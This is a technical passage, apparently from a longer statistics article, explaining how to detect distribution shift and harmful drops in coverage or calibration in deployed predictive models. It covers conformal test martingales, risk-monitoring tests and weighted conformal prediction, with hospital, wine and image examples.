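A bettor can combine several degrees, but five possible stakes for each of four degrees give 625 combinations, each with only a small share of the money. Hallberg Szabadváry therefore runs a separate jumper for each degree and multiplies their bets. In one test, a model trained on white wines predicted the quality of red wines. Combining degrees 1 and 2 reduced the median delay from 86 wines to 83 at an alarm threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of a million. In another experiment, on shuffled data without drift, the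 combined jumpers ended with a wealth of about 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 10⁻⁸ for the ordinary jumper. This lower wealth is a disadvantage if a change comes later.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of bet. Vovk and colleagues also tested a switch from white wines to red, using the Simple Jumper and an alarm threshold of 100. For a random forest, the median delay before an alarm was 70 wines with the signed error and 222 with the absolute error, presumably because the model misjudged red wines mostly in one direction. With the absolute error of a support vector machine instead, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm during 1,000 red wines.

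### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

These tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. To control the average run length instead, Vovk and colleagues apply two classical procedures to the wealth Sₙ after n cases. CUSUM takes the largest growth since any earlier time, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the growth since every earlier time:

CUSUM = max Sₙ/Sᵢ and Shiryaev–Roberts = Σ Sₙ/Sᵢ, over all i from 0 to n − 1.

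Neither CUSUM nor Shiryaev–Roberts requires the full history. After each case, CUSUM becomes f(p) × max(previous value, 1), and Shiryaev–Roberts becomes f(p) × (previous value + 1). For the linear bettor in the worked example, the Shiryaev–Roberts values are 1.4, 2.8, 5.6, 8.9 and 9.1. With an alarm threshold of c, both procedures have an average run length of at least c.

The time to a false alarm still varies a lot. Vovk and colleagues simulated Shiryaev–Roberts 100,000 times without drift, using a threshold of a million. The average run length was 1.125 million cases, but a quarter of the alarms came within 320,000. For a hospital that plans to retrain its model after a million cases, they suggest CUSUM with a threshold of 400,000, which raised a false alarm within a million cases in 0.8% of simulations.

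### When new cases start to look normal

The reference set grows with every case, so after a change it fills up with cases from the new distribution, and later cases look less and less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In one of their simulations, the average score rose by one standard deviation after 400 normal cases. The p-values moved sharply away from 0.5, then gradually returned towards it over the next 2,000 cases. One of Vovk and colleagues' wine martingales stopped growing about 900 red wines after the change.

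We can estimate the cost for a linear bet. Suppose the reference set held n cases before the change, and the average p-value of new cases compared with those n differs from 0.5 by d. After j new cases have joined, the difference is only d × n/(n + j), because new cases compared with each other average 0.5. The log of the wealth grows roughly in proportion to the square of this difference. Adding up the growth shows that m cases after the change provide about as much evidence as

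nm/(n + m)

cases would have provided without contamination. This number is always below n, however long the drift lasts.

When group C grows to half of all patients, the average p-value falls to 0.439. The best linear bet then needs about 230 uncontaminated cases to reach a wealth of 100. With contamination, the typical delay depends on the number of cases before the change:

| Cases before the change | Delay |
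|---|---|
| Unlimited | 230 |
| 2,000 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 500 | 430 |
| 250 | about 3,000 |
| 200 | usually no alarm |

### Keeping the reference set fixed

Comparing every new case with the same n reference cases, the obvious remedy, raises false alarms because a finite reference set never matches the population exactly. If its scores happen to be slightly low, new scores will look slightly high forever. The average p-value typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(12n), or 0.013 for 500 reference cases. A bettor who learns the direction of this error gains about 1/(2n) in log wealth per case. With 500 reference cases, the wealth typically passes 20, the threshold for α = 5%, after about 3,000 cases without drift, and a larger reference set only delays this false alarm.

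Shaer and colleagues solve this by subtracting from every bet the most that such an error could have earned. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the difference between the share of reference scores below a value and the true share in the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, this difference is at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

for every value at once. The bet, apart from a scaling constant and some smoothing, becomes

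1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where η is the stake, which the bettor adjusts as p-values arrive. With δ = 10%, the correction for 500 reference cases is √(ln 20/1,000) = 0.055.

| Reference cases | Typical error in average p-value | Correction, δ = 10% | Correction, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

The guarantee is now that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reference set is good enough to keep the false-alarm probability at or below α. Shaer and colleagues use δ = 10% and α = 5% in their simulations, which allows an overall false-alarm probability of up to 14.5%.

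The test is certain to detect a lasting change eventually if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than ε. If the difference exceeds ε by Δ, the expected delay is at most of order ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ². The theory gives no guarantee for smaller changes.

The correction therefore slows the detection of subtle drifts. When C grows, the average p-value moves by 0.061. With 2,000 reference cases, this shift exceeds the correction by 0.034, and the martingale takes roughly 750 cases to reach 100 with the best linear bet, compared with 260 when the reference set grows. With 500 reference cases, the shift exceeds the correction by only 0.007, and the martingale takes roughly 19,000 cases, compared with 430 when the reference set grows.

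Shaer and colleagues tested larger changes, and the fixed set did better. They monitored the uncertainty of an image classifier as photographs changed from clean to artificially corrupted, for example with blur or snow. The test with the fixed set detected the change sooner with 500 or more reference images, but not with 100. Its advantage grew with the size of the reference set. Contamination can't fully explain this, because it has less effect when the reference set is large. With 2,000 reference cases, the first 100 cases after a change are equivalent to 95 uncontaminated ones. Some of the advantage probably comes from other differences between the tests, such as how they scale their stakes.

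### Wealth lost before a late change

Contamination is worst when a change comes early. When a change comes late, the main problem is the wealth the martingale has already lost. Vovk and colleagues found that after a million cases without drift, the Simple Jumper's median wealth was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, which means it shrank by a factor of about 50 every thousand cases.

One partial remedy is to bet less when there is little sign of drift. Shaer and colleagues set any stake below 0.1 to zero, which sped up detection for both their test and the standard one. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends a composite that averages five jumpers with different transfer rates. One of them redistributes all its money before every case, so its bets cancel, its wealth stays at 1, and the composite never falls below 1/5. But that jumper never gains anything, and the other four can still lose almost everything before a late change.

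Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay before an ordinary conformal test martingale detects a change can grow in proportion to T, the number of cases before the change. This happens in their example even though the bet matches the change exactly. Each case before the change lowers log wealth by 0.041 on average, and each case after it raises log wealth by at most 0.459. Recovery therefore takes at least 0.09T cases.

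Contamination makes this example much worse. Just after the change, the average gain is only 0.041 per case, and it falls to zero once there are almost as many new cases as old ones. By then the bettor has typically won back less than 40% of the loss, so for large T there is usually no alarm.

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts don't need to recover the lost wealth, but they can also be slow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give examples in which the delay is at least of order √γ, where γ is the required average run length. In one, a linear bettor makes the wrong bet because the change leaves the average p-value at 0.5. In another, the bettor divides the money between two bets. The wrong bet loses money more slowly before the change, so the right one has almost none left when the change comes. Measuring growth from a later time doesn't help, because most of the money is still on the wrong bet. The Simple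 Jumper's 1% transfers largely protect it from this imbalance.

Their solution is to start a new bettor at every case, as in the e-detector framework, with the money divided as it was at the beginning. The delay is then about

- log(T)/KL, if the false-alarm probability is limited;
- log(γ)/KL, if the average run length is controlled.

If T rises from a thousand to a million, the first of these delays only doubles, whereas a delay proportional to T becomes a thousand times longer. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that, for late changes, no valid test can do better to first order. (For average run length, this requires a limit on early false alarms too.)

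The full method also learns which ranks to bet on, so that it can achieve these delays without knowing the change in advance. It divides the stream into short blocks and counts how often each range of p-values occurred in the previous block. It then reorders the ranks so that the recently common ones come last, and bets on those. The bets are fair because the reordering depends only on earlier p-values. But as written, the algorithm updates about t²/2 bets at case t, or 50 million at the ten-thousandth case.

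The simulations use a simpler version with a single power bet, θ = 0.15, and α = 5%. The scores are normally distributed, and their mean rises from 0 to 1.2 after T cases. Each of the 50 runs per setting continues for another 5T cases.

| T | Ordinary martingale: runs with alarm | Restarted: runs with alarm | Restarted: median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | none within 1,250 cases |
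| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Setting θ = 0.15 makes the ordinary martingale recover more slowly than it has to. On average, each case before the change lowers log wealth by 1.05, and each case after it adds at most 0.28. Even without contamination, recovery would take nearly four cases after the change for every one before it. At θ = 0.5, the average loss is 0.19 and the average gain is at most 0.59, so recovery could take as few as T/3 cases. When T is 1,000, that is still hundreds of cases, compared with 37 for the restarted version.

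The restarted version often fails at T = 250 because contamination sets in before it has enough evidence. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if T is fixed, no test with a false-alarm probability of at most α under every distribution can guarantee a detection probability above α for every possible change. A stream that changes early looks much like one that never changed, and monitoring for longer adds only post-change cases. A hospital can improve its chances of detecting a change by collecting more calibration cases before deployment, since these count towards T.

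Several Python packages implement conformal test martingales. The package online-cp has Hallberg Szabadváry's bets, and Hennhöfer and colleagues cover martingales in their guide to nonconform. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* compares the Simple Jumper with a "plug-in" martingale, which estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets on it. After a mild shift, the jumper raised an alarm within 192 cases and the plug-in martingale within 409.

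### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence that the scores are not exchangeable, but coverage may not have fallen. The table shows this for the three hospital drifts, giving the average number of cases needed to reach a wealth of 100 if the drift is present from the start, the reference set is unlimited and the bettor knows in advance what the change will be.

| | Marginal coverage | Average p-value | Cases, best possible bet | Cases, best linear bet |
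|---|---|---|---|---|
| C grows to 50% of patients | 81.9% | 0.44 | 120 | 230 |
| Errors shrink in A and B and grow in C | 90.0% | 0.53 | 240 | 1,100 |
| B and C exchange error sizes | 90.0% | 0.50 | no detection | no detection |

When errors shrink in A and B and grow in C, a good bettor raises an alarm although marginal coverage is exactly on target. The linear bettor gains wealth because most patients have become easier to predict, which makes p-values larger on average. Its alarm would look like good news, even though coverage in C has fallen. No bet on the pooled scores can detect the exchange of error sizes between B and C.

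The score determines which changes the test can detect. In the wine experiments, the score that raised the fastest alarms, with a median delay of 29 wines, ignored the outcome and measured only each wine's distance to the nearest one in the training data. This score would react to unfamiliar wines even if the model predicted them perfectly. Scores based on prediction errors may not react to a covariate shift that the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the model then doesn't need retraining. Serial dependence between cases can also cause an alarm, even if their distribution doesn't change.

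The absence of an alarm doesn't show that coverage is on target. An unlucky calibration set can leave a predictor with 88% coverage from its first day, even when the new scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. In that case, the martingale isn't expected to grow.

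## Testing for harm instead of change

A conformal test martingale can raise an alarm because most patients have become easier to predict. Such alarms are expensive if each one leads a hospital to withdraw or retrain its predictor. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test meant to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. The user chooses a risk, such as the miss rate of the prediction sets, and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than the tolerance, and benign otherwise.

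### Benign and harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that data change constantly after deployment, and that knowing the type of shift is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. In one of their examples, a classifier separates two clouds of points, and label shift reduces the share of points from class 1 from 70% to 30%. Because the clouds are far apart, the error rate of the classifier that was optimal for the old mix rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

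In another example, the clouds are half as far apart and class 1 starts at 25% of the data. Raising that share to 75% doubles the error rate from 13% to 26%, and lowering the share to 10% reduces the error rate to 9%.

Covariate shift can be harmful too. Suppose one class lies at the centre of a circle and the other along an arc on its right side. A straight line separates them well. If points from the second class later appear all the way round the circle, the label still depends on position in the same way, but the line now gets about a third of the cases wrong.

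They also ran conformal test martingales on two slow drifts between the overlapping clouds. Class 1 grew from 10% to 45% of cases in the first, which they count as benign, and from 50% to 85% in the second, which is harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the martingales had no reference data from before deployment and could detect only that class 1 had become 35 points more common. But even with reference data, a martingale's wealth measures the evidence for a change and can't be converted into an error rate.

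### The test

The test works for any loss between 0 and 1. For coverage, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the miss rate.

1. Before deployment, measure the risk on labelled cases that played no part in training or calibration. Compute an upper bound U that has a probability of at most δ₁ of being below the true risk.
2. After each new outcome, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the risk since deployment. This bound must be time-uniform, which means that the probability of its ever being above the true risk is at most δ₂.
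3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the shift is benign, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂.

Betting provides a suitable lower bound on the miss rate. For each possible rate m, one bettor bets against the hypothesis that the true rate is at most m. The lower bound is the smallest m whose bettor has not yet reached a wealth of 1/δ₂. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the bettor for the true rate ever reaches that wealth is at most δ₂.

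Suppose the hospital tests its predictor on 1,000 labelled patients and finds 100 misses. With δ₁ = 2.5%, the upper bound on the miss rate is 12%. A tolerance of 5 points raises the alarm threshold to 17%. If group C then grows to half of all patients, the miss rate becomes 18.1%, just above the threshold. The table shows how many outcomes even the best monitor would need, on average, to detect drift that was present from the start, based on the information limit log(1/δ₂)/KL with δ₂ = 2.5%.

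| Miss rate before deployment | Tolerance | Alarm threshold | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 10% | none | 10% | 120 |
| Measured on 1,000 patients | none | 12% | 240 |
| Known to be 10% | 5 points | 15% | 1,000 |
| Measured on 1,000 patients | 5 points | 17% | 9,000 |

A test that ignores benign shifts therefore needs many outcomes to detect a harmful shift that is only slightly worse than the tolerance. At 20 outcomes a week, collecting 9,000 would take more than eight years. Testing the predictor on 10,000 patients before deployment would lower the threshold to 15.6% and the number of outcomes needed to about 1,600.

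The user can also set a relative tolerance, such as a 10% increase in the risk, or a fixed limit, such as a 15% miss rate. A fixed limit removes the need for the upper bound.

Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the chosen risk. For example, if errors shrink in groups A and B but grow in group C, the overall miss rate can stay the same, and a test based on that rate would then classify the drift as benign.

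### When the risk drifts gradually

The test above assumes that the new risk is constant. If the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace it with the running risk, the average risk of all cases since deployment. The betting lower bound is valid only if all cases have the same expected loss, so they use an empirical-Bernstein lower bound instead. This bound allows the expected loss to change from case to case and is tighter when the losses vary little.

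This average can hide a recent decline in performance behind a long good record. Suppose the miss rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and 18.1% after that. The running risk passes 15% only after another 1,600 patients, and a test needs still more patients to detect this with confidence. If the miss rate stays at 10% for the first 10,000 patients instead, it takes another 16,000. If the miss rate is 10% at first and later rises to exactly 15%, the running risk never reaches 15%.

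One remedy is to replace the running average with a rolling average over the latest k periods, a distinction drawn in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026). A complete failure of coverage in period 1,000 raises the running average by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it can raise a rolling average over 100 periods by 1 percentage point. A shorter window reacts faster but makes the average noisier.

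Shekhar and Ramdas's method needs no window length. After every case, it computes an upper bound on the risk from the data in their usual order and a lower bound from the same data in reverse order, starting with the newest case. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one. Because the reversed sequence begins with the recent cases, the old ones don't dilute them. The expected delay doesn't grow with the length of the good past, and it is roughly proportional to 1/Δ² for a risk increase of size Δ. A detector that uses only the forward sequence has a delay that grows roughly with the square root of a long past. Because it uses the backward sequence, the method controls only the average run length, not the false-alarm probability. With an error rate of 0.1% for each sequence, the average run length is at least about 500 cases.

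Another option is a betting test of the hypothesis that no case has more than a 15% chance of being a miss. This hypothesis is false as soon as the current risk exceeds 15%, even if the average is still low. That is useful if the hospital wants to know about every bad month, but not if it accepts bad winters as long as the yearly average is good. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) compares betting tests with the running-risk test on prediction sets.

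### Experiments with corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points on its error rate. They fed it clean images or images with one of several corruptions, in batches of 50, and repeated each test 50 times. Clean images caused no deterioration. Of the corruptions, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. They repeated the experiment with five networks and got the same result for each.

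They also monitored prediction sets for photographs of ten kinds of object. They used 1,000 images to choose the size of the sets, aiming for a miss rate of at most 10%, and another 1,000 to bound the miss rate before deployment. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised an alarm. When they lowered the target miss rate to 5%, the sets became larger and fog reduced coverage less, but the heaviest fog still raised an alarm.

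These are sudden, artificial changes. A gradual-drift experiment used the overlapping clouds and raised the share of class 1 from 25% to 85%, by 10 percentage points every 200 cases. The running-risk test consistently detected the harm.

### Eight tasks during COVID-19

A natural experiment supports the claim that evidence of a shift is weak evidence of harm. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight classification tasks on a company's supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. For each task, Lee trained 50 models with different random seeds on data from before February 2020. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 to calibrate for 90% coverage and the other half to measure coverage before the shift. The test set was the records from after July 2020.

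All eight tasks spanned the same period, but their average loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Coverage for the sales office stayed at 99.9%, while for payment terms it fell from 90.8% to 13.7%.

Lee then applied three common shift indicators. One measures a distance between old and new data, another trains a classifier to tell them apart, and the third, the population stability index, compares their distributions with a formula from credit scoring. All three flagged all eight tasks. Their rank correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, where 1 would mean that the indicator ranked the tasks exactly by coverage loss.

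With only eight tasks, this correlation is very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.8, so the indicators could be much more informative than they look. The tasks also come from one company and share some records. The indicators could easily flag every task, because the test sets contained at least 88,000 records, enough to reveal tiny differences, and Lee's cut-off for the stability index was 0.002 instead of the usual 0.1. The range of outcomes is more convincing evidence than the correlation, since an indicator that flags every task can't distinguish a loss of 0.1 points from one of 77.

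The damage seems to have depended on which features each model relied on. The models for two of the three worst-hit tasks relied mainly on a document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test data. The sales-office model could use the sales organisation, for which the overlap was 61%. Across the eight tasks, the share of feature importance held by a model's top feature had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. However, Lee selected this measure from five candidates, and the number of possible labels also correlated with the loss, at 0.74.

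As a control, Lee repeated the exercise with data from 2018 and 2019. The losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller, which suggests that the pandemic, rather than the ordinary passage of time, caused most of the original losses.

### Late labels and few labels

Measuring harm directly requires true outcomes. If they arrive late, the test still works, but its alarm is late. The outcomes must also represent all cases. If patients who respond badly to a drug return to the hospital sooner, the first outcomes to arrive will make the predictor look worse than it is. Forecasts of overlapping periods have dependent errors, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence can cause false alarms in conformal martingales.

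If labels are scarce, a second model can guess the missing ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use true labels to correct these guesses. In each period, they estimate the risk as

η × (average guessed loss, unlabelled cases) + (average true loss, labelled cases) − η × (average guessed loss, labelled cases),

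where η controls how much weight the guesses get. Suppose η is 1 and the guessed labels imply a miss rate of 9% among the unlabelled patients. Among the labelled patients, the guesses imply 8%, but the true miss rate is 15%. The guesses are therefore 7 points too low, and the estimate is 9 + 7 = 16%.

The estimate is correct on average, however bad the guesses are, because the errors in the first and last terms cancel. This holds only if the labelled and unlabelled cases in each period come from the same distribution. If doctors order follow-up tests only for patients they are worried about, the correction will be wrong.

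Good guesses reduce the noise. With the best η, the variance falls by a fraction

ρ² × N/(N + n),

where n is the number of labelled cases, N the number of unlabelled cases and ρ the correlation between true and guessed losses. With one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases per period, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23%. Perfect guesses would reduce it by 94%, the same as having all sixteen labels.

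The gains in the experiments were modest. Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases per step, and allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a deployed monitor. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on the labelled cases alone. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm. On questions put to a small language model, the risk passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only test at about 530. Alarms came earlier when the labelling model guessed better, after an average of 450 steps with the strongest model and 509 with the weakest.

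The guarantee holds for any number of labels per batch. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that uses the same idea for weekly batches with a few human labels each. GLIDE's guarantee is only approximate, and each batch needs enough labels for its average to be roughly normally distributed.

### No labels

The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) needs true outcomes only before deployment. It trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs alone. These predictions are usually too inaccurate to replace the true errors, so the method uses them only to flag cases that probably have a large error. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that flags as many large errors as possible while at most 20% of the flags are wrong.

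After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases. The share of cases with large errors is at least

(share flagged now) − (share flagged wrongly before deployment),

provided that wrong flags have not become more common. The false-alarm guarantee depends on this assumption, and nobody can check it without new labels.

The assumption fails easily when misses are mostly a matter of chance. In the three-group example, the best available flag marks everyone in group C, even though 68% of those patients' prediction sets contain the truth. Before the drift, C makes up 20% of patients, so wrong flags make up 13.7% of all cases. If C grows to 30%, the formula gives a miss rate of at least 30 − 13.7 = 16.3%. The real miss rate is 12.7%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points, so the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues would reject this flag because it is wrong more than 20%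 of the time. But a better flag would also produce more wrong flags as the flagged group grew, though the increase would be smaller.

In their experiments, the share of flags that were wrong after the shift stayed below 25% in almost all cases but reached 40% in a few. They created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets by withholding some kinds of case from training and reintroducing them later. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On census data, they trained a model for each US state to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then used it in other states and years. There, 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

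No method of this kind can detect concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, as when the usual diagnosis for the chest X-ray haze changed in 2020. The alarm depends only on the inputs and on models fixed before deployment, so if the input distribution is the same as before, the probability of an alarm is too, however wrong the predictions have become. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

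Prediction set size is also an unreliable substitute for labels. In the fog experiment, the sets grew as the images got worse, but in Lee's worst tasks they shrank while coverage fell sharply, because the models had begun making wrong predictions with high confidence.

### Whether calibration has changed

Some models output a full probability distribution instead of one prediction set. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which monitors calibration through the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT is the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If the model gives a 30% chance that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 mmHg or less, and it falls by exactly 10, the PIT is 0.3.

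The PITs of a calibrated model are uniform between 0 and 1. An outcome falls outside the model's central 90% range when its PIT is below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the PITs also show the model's coverage. PITMonitor tests whether the PITs are independent and keep the same distribution, even if that distribution isn't uniform. It can therefore raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated, and it isn't designed to detect a model whose 90% ranges have covered only 70% of outcomes since the first day. After an alarm, the user has to compare the PITs from before and after the change to see whether calibration got better or worse.

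The method is a conformal test martingale that uses the PIT as its score and bets on the ranges where past p-values were most common. Like the restarted tests described earlier, it starts a new bettor at every case. The bettor who starts at case s gets 1/(s(s + 1)) of the initial unit, a share that shrinks quickly as s grows. With a 5% false-alarm probability, a bettor who starts at case 2,500 must multiply their money by about 125 million to raise an alarm alone.

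Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the inputs and spread. ADWIN, an older drift detector, had delays of 27, 27 and 115, and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. ADWIN was the better choice for streams of this length, although unlike PITMonitor it has no limit on false alarms over an indefinitely long stream.

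Calibration tests can also allow a tolerance. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitors models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so the predicted probabilities become too low even if the model still ranks the loans well. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only which loans were repaid early. Under a logistic model, this test depends on the calibration slope and not on the overall level. The slope measures how strongly the predictions relate to the outcomes. The main test raises an alarm only if the slope falls more than 0.1 below a low estimate of its value in the model's first years.

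On data from 2016 to 2025, a separate monitor of the level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model that Xu retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. The slope test raised no alarm for either. A third monitor, which tests for any change in the slope, signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018. That model's slope over the whole period was 0.76, well above the alarm boundary of 0.65, so the relation had weakened but not by enough to count as harmful. For the retrained model, the same monitor signalled a change in August 2019 because the slope had moved closer to its ideal value of 1.

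## Telling a change in inputs from a change in outcomes

When a monitor detects that a predictor has got worse, the right response depends on the cause. The hospital may be able to recalibrate with data it already has if only the mix of patients has changed, but it needs new outcomes and probably a new model if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared responses to drift on simulated data streams. Retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% after the rule linking outcomes to inputs changed. After a pure covariate shift, it used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

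### Reweighting the old cases

The method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives more weight to calibration cases of a kind that has become more common. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with features x at calibration and q(x) the share now. For a new patient, split conformal prediction then works like this:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration case and of the new case.
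2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting with the smallest score, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.
4. If the total never reaches 1 − α, set the threshold to infinity. This happens when the new case's own share is more than α.

In the blood-pressure example, the ten calibration scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 17. Suppose only the patients with the three largest scores are over 65, and that such patients have become twice as common relative to everyone else. Their scores each get a weight of 2, and the other scores get a weight of 1. If the new patient is over 65, the weights, including the new patient's, add up to 7 + 6 + 2 = 15, and 80% of that is 12. The running total of the weights is 11 at the score of 12 and 13 at the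 score of 17, so the threshold rises from 12 to 17.

The proof differs from the counting argument only in line 3. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which is the new one. With exchangeable data, each is equally likely to be new. Under covariate shift, making case i the new one multiplies the probability of the whole list by w(Xᵢ), because outcomes depend on inputs in the same way for old and new cases. The probability that case i is new is therefore its share of the total weight. The cases above the threshold have a total probability of at most α, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α.

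The hospital can estimate the density ratio without new outcomes by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability r of being new, the odds r/(1 − r) are proportional to that ratio, and the unknown constant cancels in step 2.

The paper tests this on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise. Under an artificial covariate shift, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. Coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. The conditions were favourable, since there were only five features and the artificial shift had exactly the form logistic regression assumes.

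### A correct average with an under-covered group

In the three-group example, C grows from 20% to 50% of patients. The density ratio is 50/20 = 2.5 in C and 50/80 = 0.625 in A and B. With a large calibration set, reweighting gives the same threshold as recalibrating on the new mix, about 2.6, but requires no new outcomes. Either method returns marginal coverage to 90%, but coverage is still only 81% in C, while it rises to 99.1% in A and B.

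*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) points out that coverage within each group is a strictly stronger guarantee than coverage under a changed mix of groups. Calibrating each group separately provides the stronger guarantee but needs plenty of cases in every group. The paper's reweighting method needs only the share of each group and can work with many small groups. If the mix of patients within a group has also changed, the hospital can combine separate calibration with reweighting, as *KMM-CP* (2026) does by computing a weighted threshold for each group.

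Unequal weights also make coverage noisier, because the threshold depends on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of calibration cases as (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 640 for our 1,000 cases. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that this figure can mislead, since the noise also depends on whether the cases with large weights have large scores. In our example they do, and Pournaderi's formula gives true coverage a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.95 without weights. Coverage therefore varies as much as it would with only about 430 unweighted cases.

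An inaccurate ratio also reduces coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a bound that limits the loss to half the average absolute error in the weights. If the hospital believes that C has grown to 40% when the true figure is 50%, the bound is 10 percentage points, while the actual loss is about 2 points.

### How WATCH works

Reweighting assumes that the relation of outcome to input hasn't changed, and inputs alone can't confirm that. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test the assumption with a conformal test martingale, the betting test described earlier, but they base it on weighted p-values:

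p = (total share of cases with larger scores) + ξ × (total share of cases with equal scores),

where the shares are those from step 2, the new case counts as equal to itself, and ξ is again random between 0 and 1. In the blood-pressure example, suppose a new patient over 65 has a score of 14, and ξ is 0.4. Only the score of 17 is larger, so the weighted p-value is (2 + 0.4 × 2)/15 = 0.19. The unweighted one is 0.13. The score is less surprising once we allow for the larger number of patients over 65.

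The weighted p-values are uniform if the relation of outcome to input is unchanged and the estimated density ratio is correct. The martingale tests this joint hypothesis, so an alarm is evidence that at least one part is false. When C grows to half of all patients, the average ordinary p-value falls to 0.44, but the average correctly weighted p-value remains 0.5. The martingale is not expected to raise an alarm, even though 19% of the prediction sets in C omit the true outcome.

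The full procedure runs two martingales:

1. The main martingale starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale on the prediction scores. The other uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance from its nearest neighbours.
2. When the input martingale passes a chosen threshold, WATCH stops adding cases to the calibration set and begins to estimate the density ratio with a classifier, which it updates after every case.
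3. From then on, WATCH uses the estimated weights for both the main martingale's p-values and the prediction sets.
4. WATCH raises an alarm if the main martingale reaches its own threshold.

The combination of results gives a diagnosis.

| Main martingale | Input martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| no alarm | no alarm | no change detected |
| no alarm | alarm | covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
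| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| alarm | no alarm | concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A moderate shift towards young adults, who are common in the old data and easy to predict, should lead to reweighting without an alarm. A population much older than the one in the old data should trigger both martingales. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should trigger only the main one.

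### The correction

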